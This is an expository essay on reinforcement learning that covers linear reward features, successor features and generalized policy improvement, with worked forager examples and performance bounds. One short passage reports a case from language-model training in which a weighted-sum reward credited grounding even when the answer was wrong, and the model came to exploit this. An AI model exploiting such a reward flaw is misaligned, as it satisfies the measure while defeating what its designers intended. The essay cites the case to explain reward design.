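# Composing goals as weighted sums of reward features: successor features, generalized policy improvement, and what linear rewards cannot express

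## Tasks as reward functions, and an example used throughout

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent (a program, a robot, a simulated animal) can learn by trial and error to get a high total numerical reward. These agents tend to be good at only one task. If the designer changes the reward, most methods require the agent to learn again from scratch.

One line of research tries to avoid that waste by writing goals as weighted sums. The designer picks a few measurable quantities, such as food collected and water collected, and specifies each new goal by giving every quantity a weight. An agent that can predict how much of each quantity its existing behaviours produce can evaluate those behaviours against a new goal, and can often combine them into a decent new behaviour immediately. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto,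 Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its modern form, building on work by Peter Dayan from 1993. The approach requires goals that can be written as a weighted sum of the chosen quantities, and it is not obvious which of the things people want can be written that way.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state *s* (where it stands, what it carries), takes an action *a*, moves to a next state *s′*, and receives a reward *r*, which is a single number. The dynamics of the environment are the probabilities of each next state given *s* and *a*. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state.

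Rewards often come late, so the agent has to count the future. It does so through the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return, and with γ = 0.5 it adds 2.5. A discount factor below 1 keeps the return finite when the agent acts forever. If every episode is sure to end, γ can equal 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards.

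The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in *s*, takes action *a*, and follows π from then on. Because *a* can differ from the action π prescribes, the agent can use Q^π to check whether deviating from π for one step would increase its expected return.

Suppose π turns left at some fork, where turning left has an action value of 5 and turning right has an action value of 8. An agent that turns right this once and then follows π again has an expected return of 8 instead of 5. In every state, the greedy policy π′ takes the action with the highest value under π. Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem guarantees that π′ is at least as good as π from every starting state.

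The reasoning is short. One greedy choice followed by a return to π cannot lose, because π's own action was among the candidates. At the next state the same comparison holds, so a second greedy choice cannot lose either, and so on down the line. Each repetition pushes the return to π one step further into the future, until discounting has shrunk everything after it to nothing and the agent is simply following π′. In symbols, with V^π(s) for the expected return from following π from state *s*:

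V^π(s) ≤ Q^π(s, π′(s)) = E[r₁ + γV^π(s₁)] ≤ E[r₁ + γQ^π(s₁, π′(s₁))] ≤ … ≤ V^π′(s)

Here s₁ is the state after the first step and E is the average over random outcomes. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, an agent can reach an optimal policy by repeatedly computing the action values of its current policy and then acting greedily on them. But those action values are specific to one reward and no longer apply if the reward changes.

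### One environment, many rewards

Barreto and colleagues hold the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor fixed and let only the reward vary. They use "task" to mean a reward function in this fixed environment.

Their motivating cases make this seem natural. An animal wants water when it is thirsty and food when it is hungry, but the river stays in the same place. A manufacturer runs a fairly stable production line while the prices of its goods fluctuate. In both cases, what the agent has learned about the consequences of its behaviour is still true, and only the value of those consequences has changed. So it makes sense to store the two kinds of knowledge separately and relearn only the values.

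Real environments change. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, 2026) lets the dynamics vary along with the reward and derives a bound on how far performance falls as the new dynamics depart from the ones the agent knows. When the dynamics are the same, the bound reduces to the older guarantees. The paper further assumes, roughly, that the environment's transition probabilities as well as its rewards are linear in known features, and its experiments are on a grid world.

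Fixing the environment still leaves an enormous variety of possible rewards. The second restriction concerns their form. A reward feature is a number computed at each step, such as "one unit of water collected"; some papers call it a cumulant. If φ is the list of reward features at a step, and *w* is the weight vector, a list of equally many numbers for how much each feature counts, then the reward is

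r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

The reward is the sum of each feature's amount multiplied by its weight. If the weights are 3 for food and 1 for water, an agent that collects two units of food and one of water in a step receives 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. A task is linear if its reward has this form at every step.

Barreto and colleagues remark that the equation is "not restrictive", since a designer can always use the reward itself as one of the features. This is correct for any single task, and a feature that copies the task's reward also covers its multiples and its mixtures with the other features. But transfer between tasks requires the features to stay fixed while the weights change, and a fixed list of features can express only the tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of those features.

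At the other extreme, the designer could give every possible transition its own feature. The weights could then reproduce any reward on transitions. But even an environment with only 100 states and 4 actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, which is too many weights to set by hand. In practice, the designer has to choose a short list of features. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one of the main limitations of the approach is that features fixed in advance may miss important aspects of the environment.

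### The weights as a language for goals

The formula is appealing because a weight vector can be read as a statement of preferences. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, use the example of a walk to work with a stop at a café. One route has length 4, coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. Someone who has already had breakfast, and who cares 1.5 times as much about distance as about coffee, gives the route a score of (−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (0 × 5) = −3. On a hungry day, the weight on food rises from 0 to 1 and the same route scores 2, without anything about the route having to be relearned. The negative weight on distance makes shorter routes score higher, and a negative weight on an object likewise makes it something to avoid.

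Only the proportions between weights matter. Doubling every weight doubles every return but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) describe the same task, and a task with two features can be described by a direction on a circle. Weights also act as rates of exchange between features. If a driving agent loses 1 point per dollar spent and 0.01 points per second on the road, then saving 100 seconds is worth a dollar, whether the trip is short or long.

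Users can tell such an agent what to do only by setting the weights, so they cannot give it a goal that no setting of the weights captures, however well it learns. This is a narrower issue than the better-known dispute over the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what a set of goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats reward as one of several ways to express goals, alongside temporal logic formulas, hard constraints and attitudes to risk. The linear form adds its own restriction, because a goal that some reward function expresses perfectly may still be impossible to express as a weighted sum of the listed features.

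*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for turning a task described in ordinary words into a linear reward. The designer keeps asking why each stated aim matters, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimize cost", and then finds a way to measure it, in this case the price of the trip in dollars. To justify the linear form, Shi and Knox cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that linear rewards are necessary to make the computation feasible, that they are generally sufficient, and that any nonlinearity can go into the features. Shi and Knox add that linear rewards are easier to interpret and that their own method of fitting weights only makes sense for linear rewards. Most of these arguments are about convenience. The claim that linear rewards are generally sufficient is the one that concerns which tasks people can specify, and it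 depends heavily on who chose the features and for what purpose.

Even where the features are adequate, finding the right weights can be hard. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Participants watched pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences marked, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. Five saw only the returns that their weights gave to each clip. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. The first group averaged about 50 adjustments each, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of runs. The group with the score averaged 44 adjustments, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs. The groups were tiny and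 the standard errors were around 20 percentage points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. But the unaided group's result suggests that practitioners can adjust eight weights dozens of times and still get them wrong.

*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), however, found that a fairly wide range of weights worked for simulated arm movements. With no effort penalty, varying the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, but too large an effort penalty could make the agent fail the task.

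Neither study tests whether a weighted sum of the chosen features can express the objective. Muslimani and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the features suffice. Without that assumption, the reward can also be wrong in a way that no tuning of the weights can fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example from language model training. The reward was a weighted sum of a term for a correct answer and a term for grounding, minus penalties for cost, redundancy and number of actions. It shaped behaviour better than correctness alone did. The designers wanted to reward grounding only in a correct answer, but the sum rewarded grounding whether or not the answer was correct, and the model came to exploit this.

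### Four trips

A much smaller case raises the general question. A forager chooses one of four options. Trip A brings back 10 units of food and no water, trip B brings back 10 units of water and no food, and trip C brings back 4 units of each. Option D is to stay at home and get nothing.

*The Option Keyboard* (2021) uses an earlier, more elaborate version of this set-up, in which an agent walks around a grid picking up items that contain two nutrients in different proportions. The agent's high-level actions are the eight weight vectors that put −1, 0 or 1 on each nutrient, excluding the one where both weights are 0. The example here omits the walking, so the agent only has to choose among the four trips.

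Every trip ends, so the discount factor can be 1 and the return is a plain total. It also makes no difference whether the forager weights its rewards step by step or weights the totals at the end. Say trip C consists of four steps with one unit of food and one of water on each. Under weights (1, 1) every step earns 2, which comes to 8 over the trip, and the totals give 4 + 4 = 8 as well. The same exchange works with discounting, since the discount shrinks all the features of a step alike. (Successor features, the expected discounted totals of each reward feature under a policy, rest on this bit of algebra.) Here, then, the two totals are all the forager needs to know about a trip in order to score it under any weights:

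| Trip | Food | Water | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| D (stay home) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weights of (1, 1) treat a unit of food and a unit of water as equally good, so trips A and B tie at 10 and C comes third. With (1, 0), the forager cares only about food, so A is best and B is worth no more than staying at home. With (1, −1), the forager wants food and wants to avoid water. A is still best, B is worse than staying at home, and C is worth the same as staying at home because its water cancels its food.

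Suppose the forager works for a user who wants at least 3 units of food and at least 3 units of water on every trip. The request is clear, and only trip C meets it. If the forager alternated between A and B, it would average 5 units of each, but no single trip would meet the request.

However, we can instruct the forager only by setting two weights, and it takes the trip with the highest score. None of the three weight vectors in the table makes it take trip C, but there are infinitely many others, including lopsided and negative ones. Would any pair of weights make it take trip C?

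## Successor features: predicting what a policy will collect

We can try out weights on the forager's four trips because the table lists what each trip brings back. An agent in a larger environment has no such table, so it has to predict how much food and water each of its policies will collect from any state. These predictions are called successor features.

They follow from the definition of action value. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be the lists of reward features at successive steps, and let E be the average over outcomes when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows π afterwards. For a linear task,

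Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w

= ψ^π(s, a)·w

The first line is the definition, and the second replaces each reward with its weighted sum of features. The third moves *w* outside the average, which works because *w* is the same at every step and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The remaining average is ψ, a list with one number per feature. The third line would not follow if the reward at each step were the smaller of the food and water collected, because we cannot calculate the average of the smaller amount from the two average amounts.

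Suppose π leads the forager past a stream to an orchard. The forager collects nothing on the first step, one unit of water on the second and two units of food on the third, and then the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the successor features of the first step are 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 for food and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for water. The route is worth 2.52 under weights (1, 1) and 0.72 under (1, −1), and the forager can calculate both values without walking the route again.

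*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this zero-shot policy evaluation, meaning that the agent can evaluate an old policy on a new task without further learning. Barreto and colleagues point out that relearning the value of every old policy on each new task would be a poor use of effort, since those policies may be mediocre at it. With successor features, each evaluation requires one dot product.

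### Learning the predictions from experience

Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses the prediction at one step through the prediction at the next:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γψ^π(s₁, π(s₁))]

Ordinary action values satisfy the same equation with the reward in place of φ₁. Each entry of ψ is therefore the action value that π would have if one feature were the whole reward, and any method that learns action values can learn it. Temporal-difference methods, for example, adjust an estimate ψ̃ after every step:

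ψ̃(s, a) ← ψ̃(s, a) + α[φ₁ + γψ̃(s₁, π(s₁)) − ψ̃(s, a)]

The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a better one that includes what the agent has just collected. The step size α sets how much of that gap each update closes. If the forager starts with estimates of zero and uses α = 1, its first walk to the orchard leaves the estimate for the first step at (0, 0), with food listed first. The second walk changes it to (0, 0.9), because the estimate for the next step now includes the water, and the third changes it to the correct value, (1.62, 0.9).

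This update does not use the weights *w*, so a forager sent out for food also learns how much water its route yields. The current task still affects learning indirectly, because it influences where the agent goes and therefore what data it gathers. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that multiplying the update's error by *w* gives the ordinary temporal-difference error for task *w*.

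Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993 is the special case with one indicator feature per state, equal to 1 when the agent enters that state and 0 otherwise. Each entry of ψ is the expected discounted number of visits to a state, and each weight is the reward for entering it. These features can express any reward that depends only on the state entered, but in an environment with 100 states every prediction is a list of 100 numbers. Barreto and colleagues observe that there is no point in having more features than rewarded transitions, so two features are enough if only the stream and the orchard give reward.

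### Finding the weights of a new task

Sometimes the user supplies *w*. Otherwise the agent can estimate it from the rewards it receives, by choosing the weights that minimize the squared error Σ(rᵢ − φᵢ·w)² over the steps it has observed. If Φ is the matrix with one row of features per step, and *r* is the list of rewards, the least-squares solution is

w = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same regression, run on a set of states with known rewards. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it is usually much easier than learning ψ because the target for each step is available without waiting for later steps.

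Suppose the forager gets a reward of 3 on a step with a unit of food, 1 on a step with a unit of water, and 5 on a step with one of each. The formula returns weights of about 3.33 for food and 1.33 for water, which predict rewards of 3.33, 1.33 and 4.67. Each prediction is off by a third of a point. If the rewards are noisy, more data will improve the weights. But if the task gives a bonus point for getting both at once, no pair of weights can match the rewards exactly, however much data the agent gathers. The regression returns a best-fitting pair in either case, so the agent's designer should check the remaining errors before trusting the weights.

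The regression also requires features that vary independently. If food and water always arrived together in equal amounts, weights of (3, 1) and (2, 2) would predict identical rewards. ΦᵀΦ would then have no inverse, and we could not tell from the data which of the two tasks had produced the rewards.

### Where the features come from

*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) identifies two fundamental questions in implementing the approach: where the features come from and which policies to learn. The simplest answer to the first is for the designer to write the features by hand. For example, a feature could equal 1 whenever the agent picks up an object of a certain type.

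*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the rewards of the training tasks as features. If the forager trains on two tasks, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), their rewards are r₁ = food + water and r₂ = food − water. Food is then (r₁ + r₂)/2 and water is (r₁ − r₂)/2, so every weighted sum of food and water is also a weighted sum of r₁ and r₂. For instance, the task with weights (3, 1) has the reward 2r₁ + r₂.

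In general, if the rows of a matrix *W* are the weight vectors of the training tasks, their rewards are r = Wφ. If *W* has as many linearly independent rows as there are features, we can recover the features as φ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀr, so the switch loses no information. Training tasks with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) fail this condition because both weight food and water equally, so we can't use their rewards to tell the two apart.

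With these features, ψ is a list of ordinary action values, one for each training task. But this requires one feature per training task, whereas a fitted set can condense many tasks into a few features. In their earlier paper, Barreto and colleagues fitted features to data from the first 20 of 250 tasks. An agent collected objects in four rooms, and the value of each type of object kept changing. Agents with fitted features seemed to reach good performance sooner than agents with features that predicted the rewards exactly. The researchers suggest this was because the fitted features were active almost everywhere and so gave the agent more to learn from.

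Learned features do not always work so well. Carvalho, Filos and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators*, trained agents in a grid world to pick up one type of object at a time, then tested them on combinations of objects to collect and avoid. A standard network did significantly worse with learned features than with hand-designed ones. A network split into modules, each computing features from its own part of the state, learned features that worked as well as the hand-designed ones. Both networks used the same training losses when learning features, so the architecture seems to have made the difference.

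Learning φ and ψ together can also cause representation collapse, in which the features become the same in every state. Suppose a network sets every feature to 1 in every state and, with γ = 0.9, every successor feature to 10. Then the Bellman equation holds exactly, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the temporal-difference error is zero. But the predictions are useless because they are the same for every action. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, prove that such a solution exists for any discount factor below 1 and show networks drifting towards it when they learn from pixels.

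Chua and colleagues keep the features from becoming constant by training the network to predict rewards and action values, which constant features cannot do if the rewards vary. In mazes and simulated robot control, this method matched or outperformed earlier remedies, such as making the network reconstruct its input. But features learned this way may leave out anything the training tasks did not reward.

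Other methods learn features without rewards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists several, including autoencoders (networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it), contrastive learning and prediction of future features, and notes that forward-backward representations avoid learning state features explicitly. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained a network to predict the features of future states from those of the current state and the agent's actions. The features of different states grew more similar during training, though they did not collapse completely. This shrinks the set of rewards that weighted sums of the features can express.

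Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

‖E[φφᵀ] − I‖²

Here E[φφᵀ] contains the average product of each pair of features, and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when each feature has an average square of 1 and any two different features have an average product of 0. Up to a constant, E[φφᵀ] is also the matrix ΦᵀΦ that the regression for *w* inverts, so the penalty helps keep that regression solvable. Jajoo and colleagues found that even a small penalty prevented the increase in similarity. Their agents were competitive with those trained by more complicated methods, and succeeded on some datasets that covered the environment poorly and on which those methods did badly.

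### One network for many policies

An agent that stores a separate ψ for every policy can store only so many. Borsa and colleagues use a single network, a universal successor features approximator, to cover a continuum of policies. They label each policy with a weight vector *z* for which it is optimal, and give *z* to the network as an extra input. The value of that policy on task *w* is then

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

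The vector *z* determines which policy is followed, and *w* gives the reward weights used to evaluate it. With z = (1, 0) and w = (1, −1), the formula gives the value of the best food-gathering policy when food is rewarded and water is penalized.

During training, the agent acts on a task *w* and uses each transition to update ψ for several vectors *z* drawn at random near *w*. For each *z*, the update assumes that the next action is the action *b* that maximizes ψ(s₁, b, z)·z. This lets the agent learn about policies it has never followed.

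Borsa and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room containing TVs, balls, hats and balloons. They trained the agent on four tasks, each of which rewarded one type of object, and then gave it new combinations of these rewards without further training. It did considerably better than networks that took *w* as an input and produced a single value without separating it into ψ and *w*. This held even when some objects had negative weights, which never occurred in training.

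However, the network's policy labelled with the new task's own weights performed worse than generalized policy improvement, which takes the action with the highest value under any of the four training policies. Sampling *z* more widely during training nearly closed this gap. Adding the new policy to the other four sometimes made performance worse, and the researchers think errors in its ψ were a likely cause.

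We should expect such errors where the best policy changes abruptly. Suppose the forager walks to a fork and then chooses either trip A, which yields 10 units of food, or trip B, which yields 10 units of water. When the weight on water in *z* overtakes the weight on food, the successor features of the walk jump from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Near the switch, a network that interpolates smoothly may predict something like (5, 5), which neither trip provides.

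### When the predictions fail

Errors in ψ and errors in *w* affect the value separately. If tildes mark the agent's estimates,

ψ̃·w̃ − ψ·w = (ψ̃ − ψ)·w̃ + ψ·(w̃ − w)

The first term comes from wrong predictions. An error in the water predicted for a policy distorts that policy's value on every task with a nonzero weight on water and has no effect on other tasks. The second term comes from wrong weights. A wrong weight affects only the current task, but it shifts the value of every policy in proportion to how much of that feature the policy collects. For a policy that collects 100 units of food, an error of 0.1 in the weight on food shifts the value by 10 points.

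A third error arises if the task's reward is not linear in the features. If the best weighted sum differs from the true reward by up to 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, the value can be off by as much as 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Barreto and colleagues (2018) prove a related bound for policies built by generalized policy improvement, which suggests that performance should degrade gradually as tasks depart from the linear form.

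Successor features also depend on the dynamics, so if the river moves, the agent's old ψ is wrong for every task. Nikulski trained a universal successor features approximator on small grid worlds where moves went in the intended direction either 65% or 95% of the time. Its value estimates were most accurate in worlds where moves did so slightly less than 80% of the time, near the average of the two training rates. Across a range of test worlds, it chose the optimal action in 86.7% of states on average, compared with 93.6% for a network that also received a description of the dynamics. Even with that description, the network applies new dynamics exactly only to the first step.

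Finally, ψ^π describes only π. Suppose the forager has one policy that goes to the stream and stays there, and another that goes to the orchard and stays there. If a new task rewards food and water equally, the forager can calculate exactly what each policy is worth. But neither policy visits both places, and evaluating them does not produce a policy that does.

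## Generalized policy improvement: building a policy for a new task from old ones

The standard way to combine old policies into a new one is generalized policy improvement (GPI). Ordinary policy improvement takes, in each state, the action with the highest value under a single policy. GPI does the same with a policy library, the set of policies the agent has already learned. In each state, the agent computes the value of every action under every policy in the library, and takes the action with the highest value of all:

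π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q^πᵢ(s, a) = argmax_a max_i ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·w

With ten policies and four actions, the agent compares 40 numbers at each step, each a single dot product. Because it makes a new comparison in every state, it can act on one policy's values now and another's later.

Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good on the new task as every policy in the library, whatever state the agent starts from. Their theorem also allows for errors. If no estimated action value is off by more than ε, then

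Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, GPI falls short of the best old policy by at most 0.2. The same bound applies to ordinary policy improvement.

The proof resembles the one for a single policy. Suppose the estimates are exact, and write Q_max(s, a) for the highest value of action *a* under any policy in the library. Let the agent take *a*, arrive in s₁ and choose its next action by GPI. That choice has the highest Q_max of any action in s₁, so it scores at least as well as the action that any old policy πᵢ would take there. Therefore

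E[r₁ + γQ_max(s₁, π(s₁))] ≥ E[r₁ + γQ^πᵢ(s₁, πᵢ(s₁))] = Q^πᵢ(s, a)

This holds for every πᵢ, so the left side is at least Q_max(s, a). Repeating the argument at each later step leaves only the value of the GPI policy, just as in the earlier proof. If the estimates contain errors, each repetition can lose up to (1 + γ)ε. These losses add up to at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ), and converting estimated values back to true values adds at most another ε, for a total of at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

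In practice, overestimates do more damage than underestimates, because the maximum picks out the highest estimate. If one policy in ten has an inflated value for some action, the agent takes that action. Barreto and colleagues kept updating the successor features of whichever old policy supplied the highest value, so acting on an overestimate also produced the data to correct it.

### Two rooms

Suppose the forager starts in room 1, which contains a unit of food, and then passes through room 2, which contains a unit of water. In each room it can take the item or leave it, and either action uses one step and moves it on. Its food policy takes only the food, and its water policy takes only the water. With a discount factor of 0.9 and weights (1, 1), the food policy earns 1 and the water policy earns 0.9.

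In room 1, taking the food is worth 1 under the food policy and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 under the water policy, which would go on to take the water. Leaving the food is worth 0 under the food policy and 0.9 under the water policy, so GPI takes the food. In room 2 it takes the water, which is worth 1 under either policy, so it earns 1.9 in total.

Ordinary improvement of either policy alone would also have found 1.9, because each item was only one action away. The library matters when collecting an item takes several actions. Suppose the forager has to walk up to an item before taking it, but can still leave a room in one step from anywhere. The food policy now earns 0.9 and the water policy 0.81. Improving the water policy alone doesn't help, because if the forager walked up to the food and then followed the water policy, it would leave without the food and reach the water a step late. Similarly, improving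 the food policy alone gives the forager no reason to walk up to the water.

With both policies in the library, the forager walks to the food because the food policy would then take it, and later to the water because the water policy would then take it. It earns 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. Barreto and colleagues note that GPI is strictly better than all the old policies when no single old policy has the highest values everywhere. Here the food policy has the highest value at the start of room 1, and the water policy has the highest value in room 2.

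### The fork

GPI can also miss a good policy. Suppose the forager stands at a fork with three roads. Road A gives (1, 0), meaning one unit of food and no water, and Road B gives (0, 1). Both end the episode immediately. Road C gives nothing but leads to a junction with three exits, which give (0.8, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each exit ends the episode.

The food policy, which is optimal for weights (1, 0), takes road A. If it ever found itself at the junction, it would take the exit with a full unit of food. The water policy takes road B, and at the junction would take the exit with a full unit of water. The new task has weights (1, 1), and the discount factor is again 0.9:

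| First action | Value if the food policy follows | Value if the water policy follows | Value if the best policy follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Road B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Road C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.44 |

GPI takes road A or road B and earns 1. The best plan takes road C and then the mixed exit, and earns 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44.

GPI would choose correctly at the junction, where the mixed exit gives an immediate reward of 1.6 and the others give 1, but the forager never gets there. At the fork, it compares values calculated as if it will follow one of the old policies after its next action, and neither old policy would take the mixed exit. Road C is only worth taking if the forager departs from its old policies twice in a row, and GPI evaluates only one departure at a time.

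Weights of (1, 1) express exactly what the user wants, so the failure comes from the policy library rather than from using a linear reward. Adding a policy trained with weights (1, 0.5) would fix it, because on that task taking road C and the mixed exit is worth 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.4) = 1.08, more than taking road A. A convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every weight vector considered, would include such a policy.

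The forager could also learn the successor features of the GPI policy itself. That policy takes the mixed exit at the junction, so its value for road C is 1.44, and a second round of improvement would find the best plan. But this requires more learning, which GPI was supposed to avoid. The option keyboard can find the best plan with only the original two policies by using different weights at the fork and at the junction.

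### How far GPI can fall below the optimum

The theorem compares GPI with the old policies, and these may all be poor at the new task. Barreto and colleagues therefore proved a second result, which compares it with the optimal policy. Suppose the library contains optimal policies for weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, and let φ_max be the largest length (norm) of the feature vector at any step. Then, for a task with weights *w*,

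Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

The gap is small if the agent has already solved a task with similar weights.

To see where this comes from, let δ be the largest difference in reward between the new task and an old one at any step. Over an endless episode, these differences add up to at most δ/(1 − γ), so the best achievable value on the new task can exceed the best on the old task by at most that much. The old policy's value can drop by at most the same amount when the agent uses it on the new task instead of the old one. The old policy is therefore within 2δ/(1 − γ) of optimal on the new task, and GPI does at least as well, apart from the penalty for errors. The difference δ is itself at most φ_max times the distance between the weight vectors.

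At the fork, φ_max is the length of (0.8, 0.8), about 1.13, and the distance from (1, 1) to (1, 0) is 1. The bound is 20 × 1.13 × 1, or about 22.6, while the true gap is 0.44. Every policy at the fork earns between 0 and 1.44, so the bound rules nothing out. It is this loose because it allows for rewards that differ by the maximum amount at every step forever, whereas the forager gets a single reward within two steps.

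Barreto and colleagues suggest that trained policies could cover the space of weights closely enough to guarantee good performance on any task. For the fork, this formula requires nearly 180 policies to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 for all non-negative weight vectors of length 1, though three policies are enough to include an optimal one for each vector. The distance between weight vectors may be more useful as a rule of thumb. For instance, an agent with limited memory could store a new policy only when its weights are far from those of every policy in the library.

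Barreto and colleagues (2018) extended the bound to tasks whose rewards are not linear in the features. The agent evaluates its policies on a linear reward that approximates the true one, and the bound gains a term for the largest difference between the two rewards at any step. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.1 adds 2 to the bound.

The 2026 extension by Nikulski covers changes in the dynamics. Let κ be a bound on the total difference between the old and new probabilities of the next state, which is 0.1 if a probability of 0.05 moves from one next state to another. If *z* denotes the weights of an old task, and ρ the largest error in the learned predictions, the gap is at most

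2/(1 − γ) × [φ_max · min(‖w − z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1 − γ)) + γφ_max‖w‖ · max κ/(1 − γ)² + ‖w‖ρ]

The minimum and maximum are over the tasks in the library. The minimum term is small if at least one old task had similar weights and dynamics. The maximum term is small only if every old task had similar dynamics, because one policy's outdated predictions can produce the highest value and so determine the action. At the fork, a κ of 0.1 for both old policies would raise the bound from 22.6 to about 333.

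In Nikulski's grid-world experiment, the full method chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states. A version trained only on different costs per step did so in 86.8%, and one trained only on different chances of slipping sideways did so in 91.3%. The comparison is not entirely even, because the full method trained in four environments and the other two versions in two each. The version trained only on slipping had the least accurate action values, with an average error of 0.263 against 0.063 for the full method, but it still chose the optimal action more often than the version trained only on costs. An agent needs only to rank the best action first, which is another reason why bounds based on errors in the values can be too pessimistic.

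### Adding the optimal values

When a new reward is the sum of two old rewards, a seemingly natural alternative to GPI is to add the optimal action values of the two old tasks and take the action with the highest sum.

At the fork, this happens to work. For food alone, the optimal values of roads A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.9, and for water alone, they are 0, 1 and 0.9. The sums are 1, 1 and 1.8, so the forager takes road C. At the junction, the mixed exit has the highest sum, and the forager earns 1.44.

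But suppose the mixed exit gives only (0.4, 0.4). The sums at the fork are the same as before, so the forager still takes road C. At the junction, the mixed exit is worth 0.8 and the other two are worth 1. The forager takes one of those two and gets 0.9, when it could have had 1 from road A or B. It could not have gotten 1.8, because that sum combined the food from one exit with the water from another, and the forager can only leave once. GPI gives road C a value of 0.9, so a forager using GPI takes road A or B and gets 1.

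Successor features rely on the fact that action values for different rewards can be added when they are all computed under the same policy. Optimal action values for different tasks generally come from different policies, so their sum may be higher than any one policy can achieve.

Liu and Ahmad (2023) draw a similar contrast in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition*. Rules that add up the best result for each sub-task overestimate the optimal value when the agent can't accomplish all the sub-tasks at once, whereas GPI underestimates it. They also class the average of the old policies' values on the new task as an overestimate. If the values are exact, the average cannot be an overestimate, because no policy's value exceeds the optimal value.

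### Bounding the values of a new policy

The sum of the optimal values for food and water is an upper limit on the optimal value for weights (1, 1), though a poor estimate of it, because no policy can collect more food than the best food policy or more water than the best water policy. The old policies also provide a lower limit, because the optimal policy does at least as well as each of them. For road C at the original fork, the lower limit is 0.9, the upper limit is 1.8, and the true optimal value is 1.44.

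*Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) uses such limits to correct the predictions of universal successor features approximators, which can be badly wrong for tasks whose weights are far from those in training. Constrained GPI raises any predicted value below the lower limit, reduces any above the upper limit, and then chooses the action as usual, with no further training.

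The upper limit also works for negative weights. Suppose the new weight vector is a weighted sum of old ones, with coefficients α₁, α₂ and so on. An old task with a positive coefficient contributes αⱼ times its optimal value. One with a negative coefficient contributes αⱼ times the smallest return that any policy could get on that task, for example its lowest reward divided by 1 − γ. Under weights (1, −1), the upper limit for the forager is the most food it could collect minus the least water it could collect, where the least water is 0.

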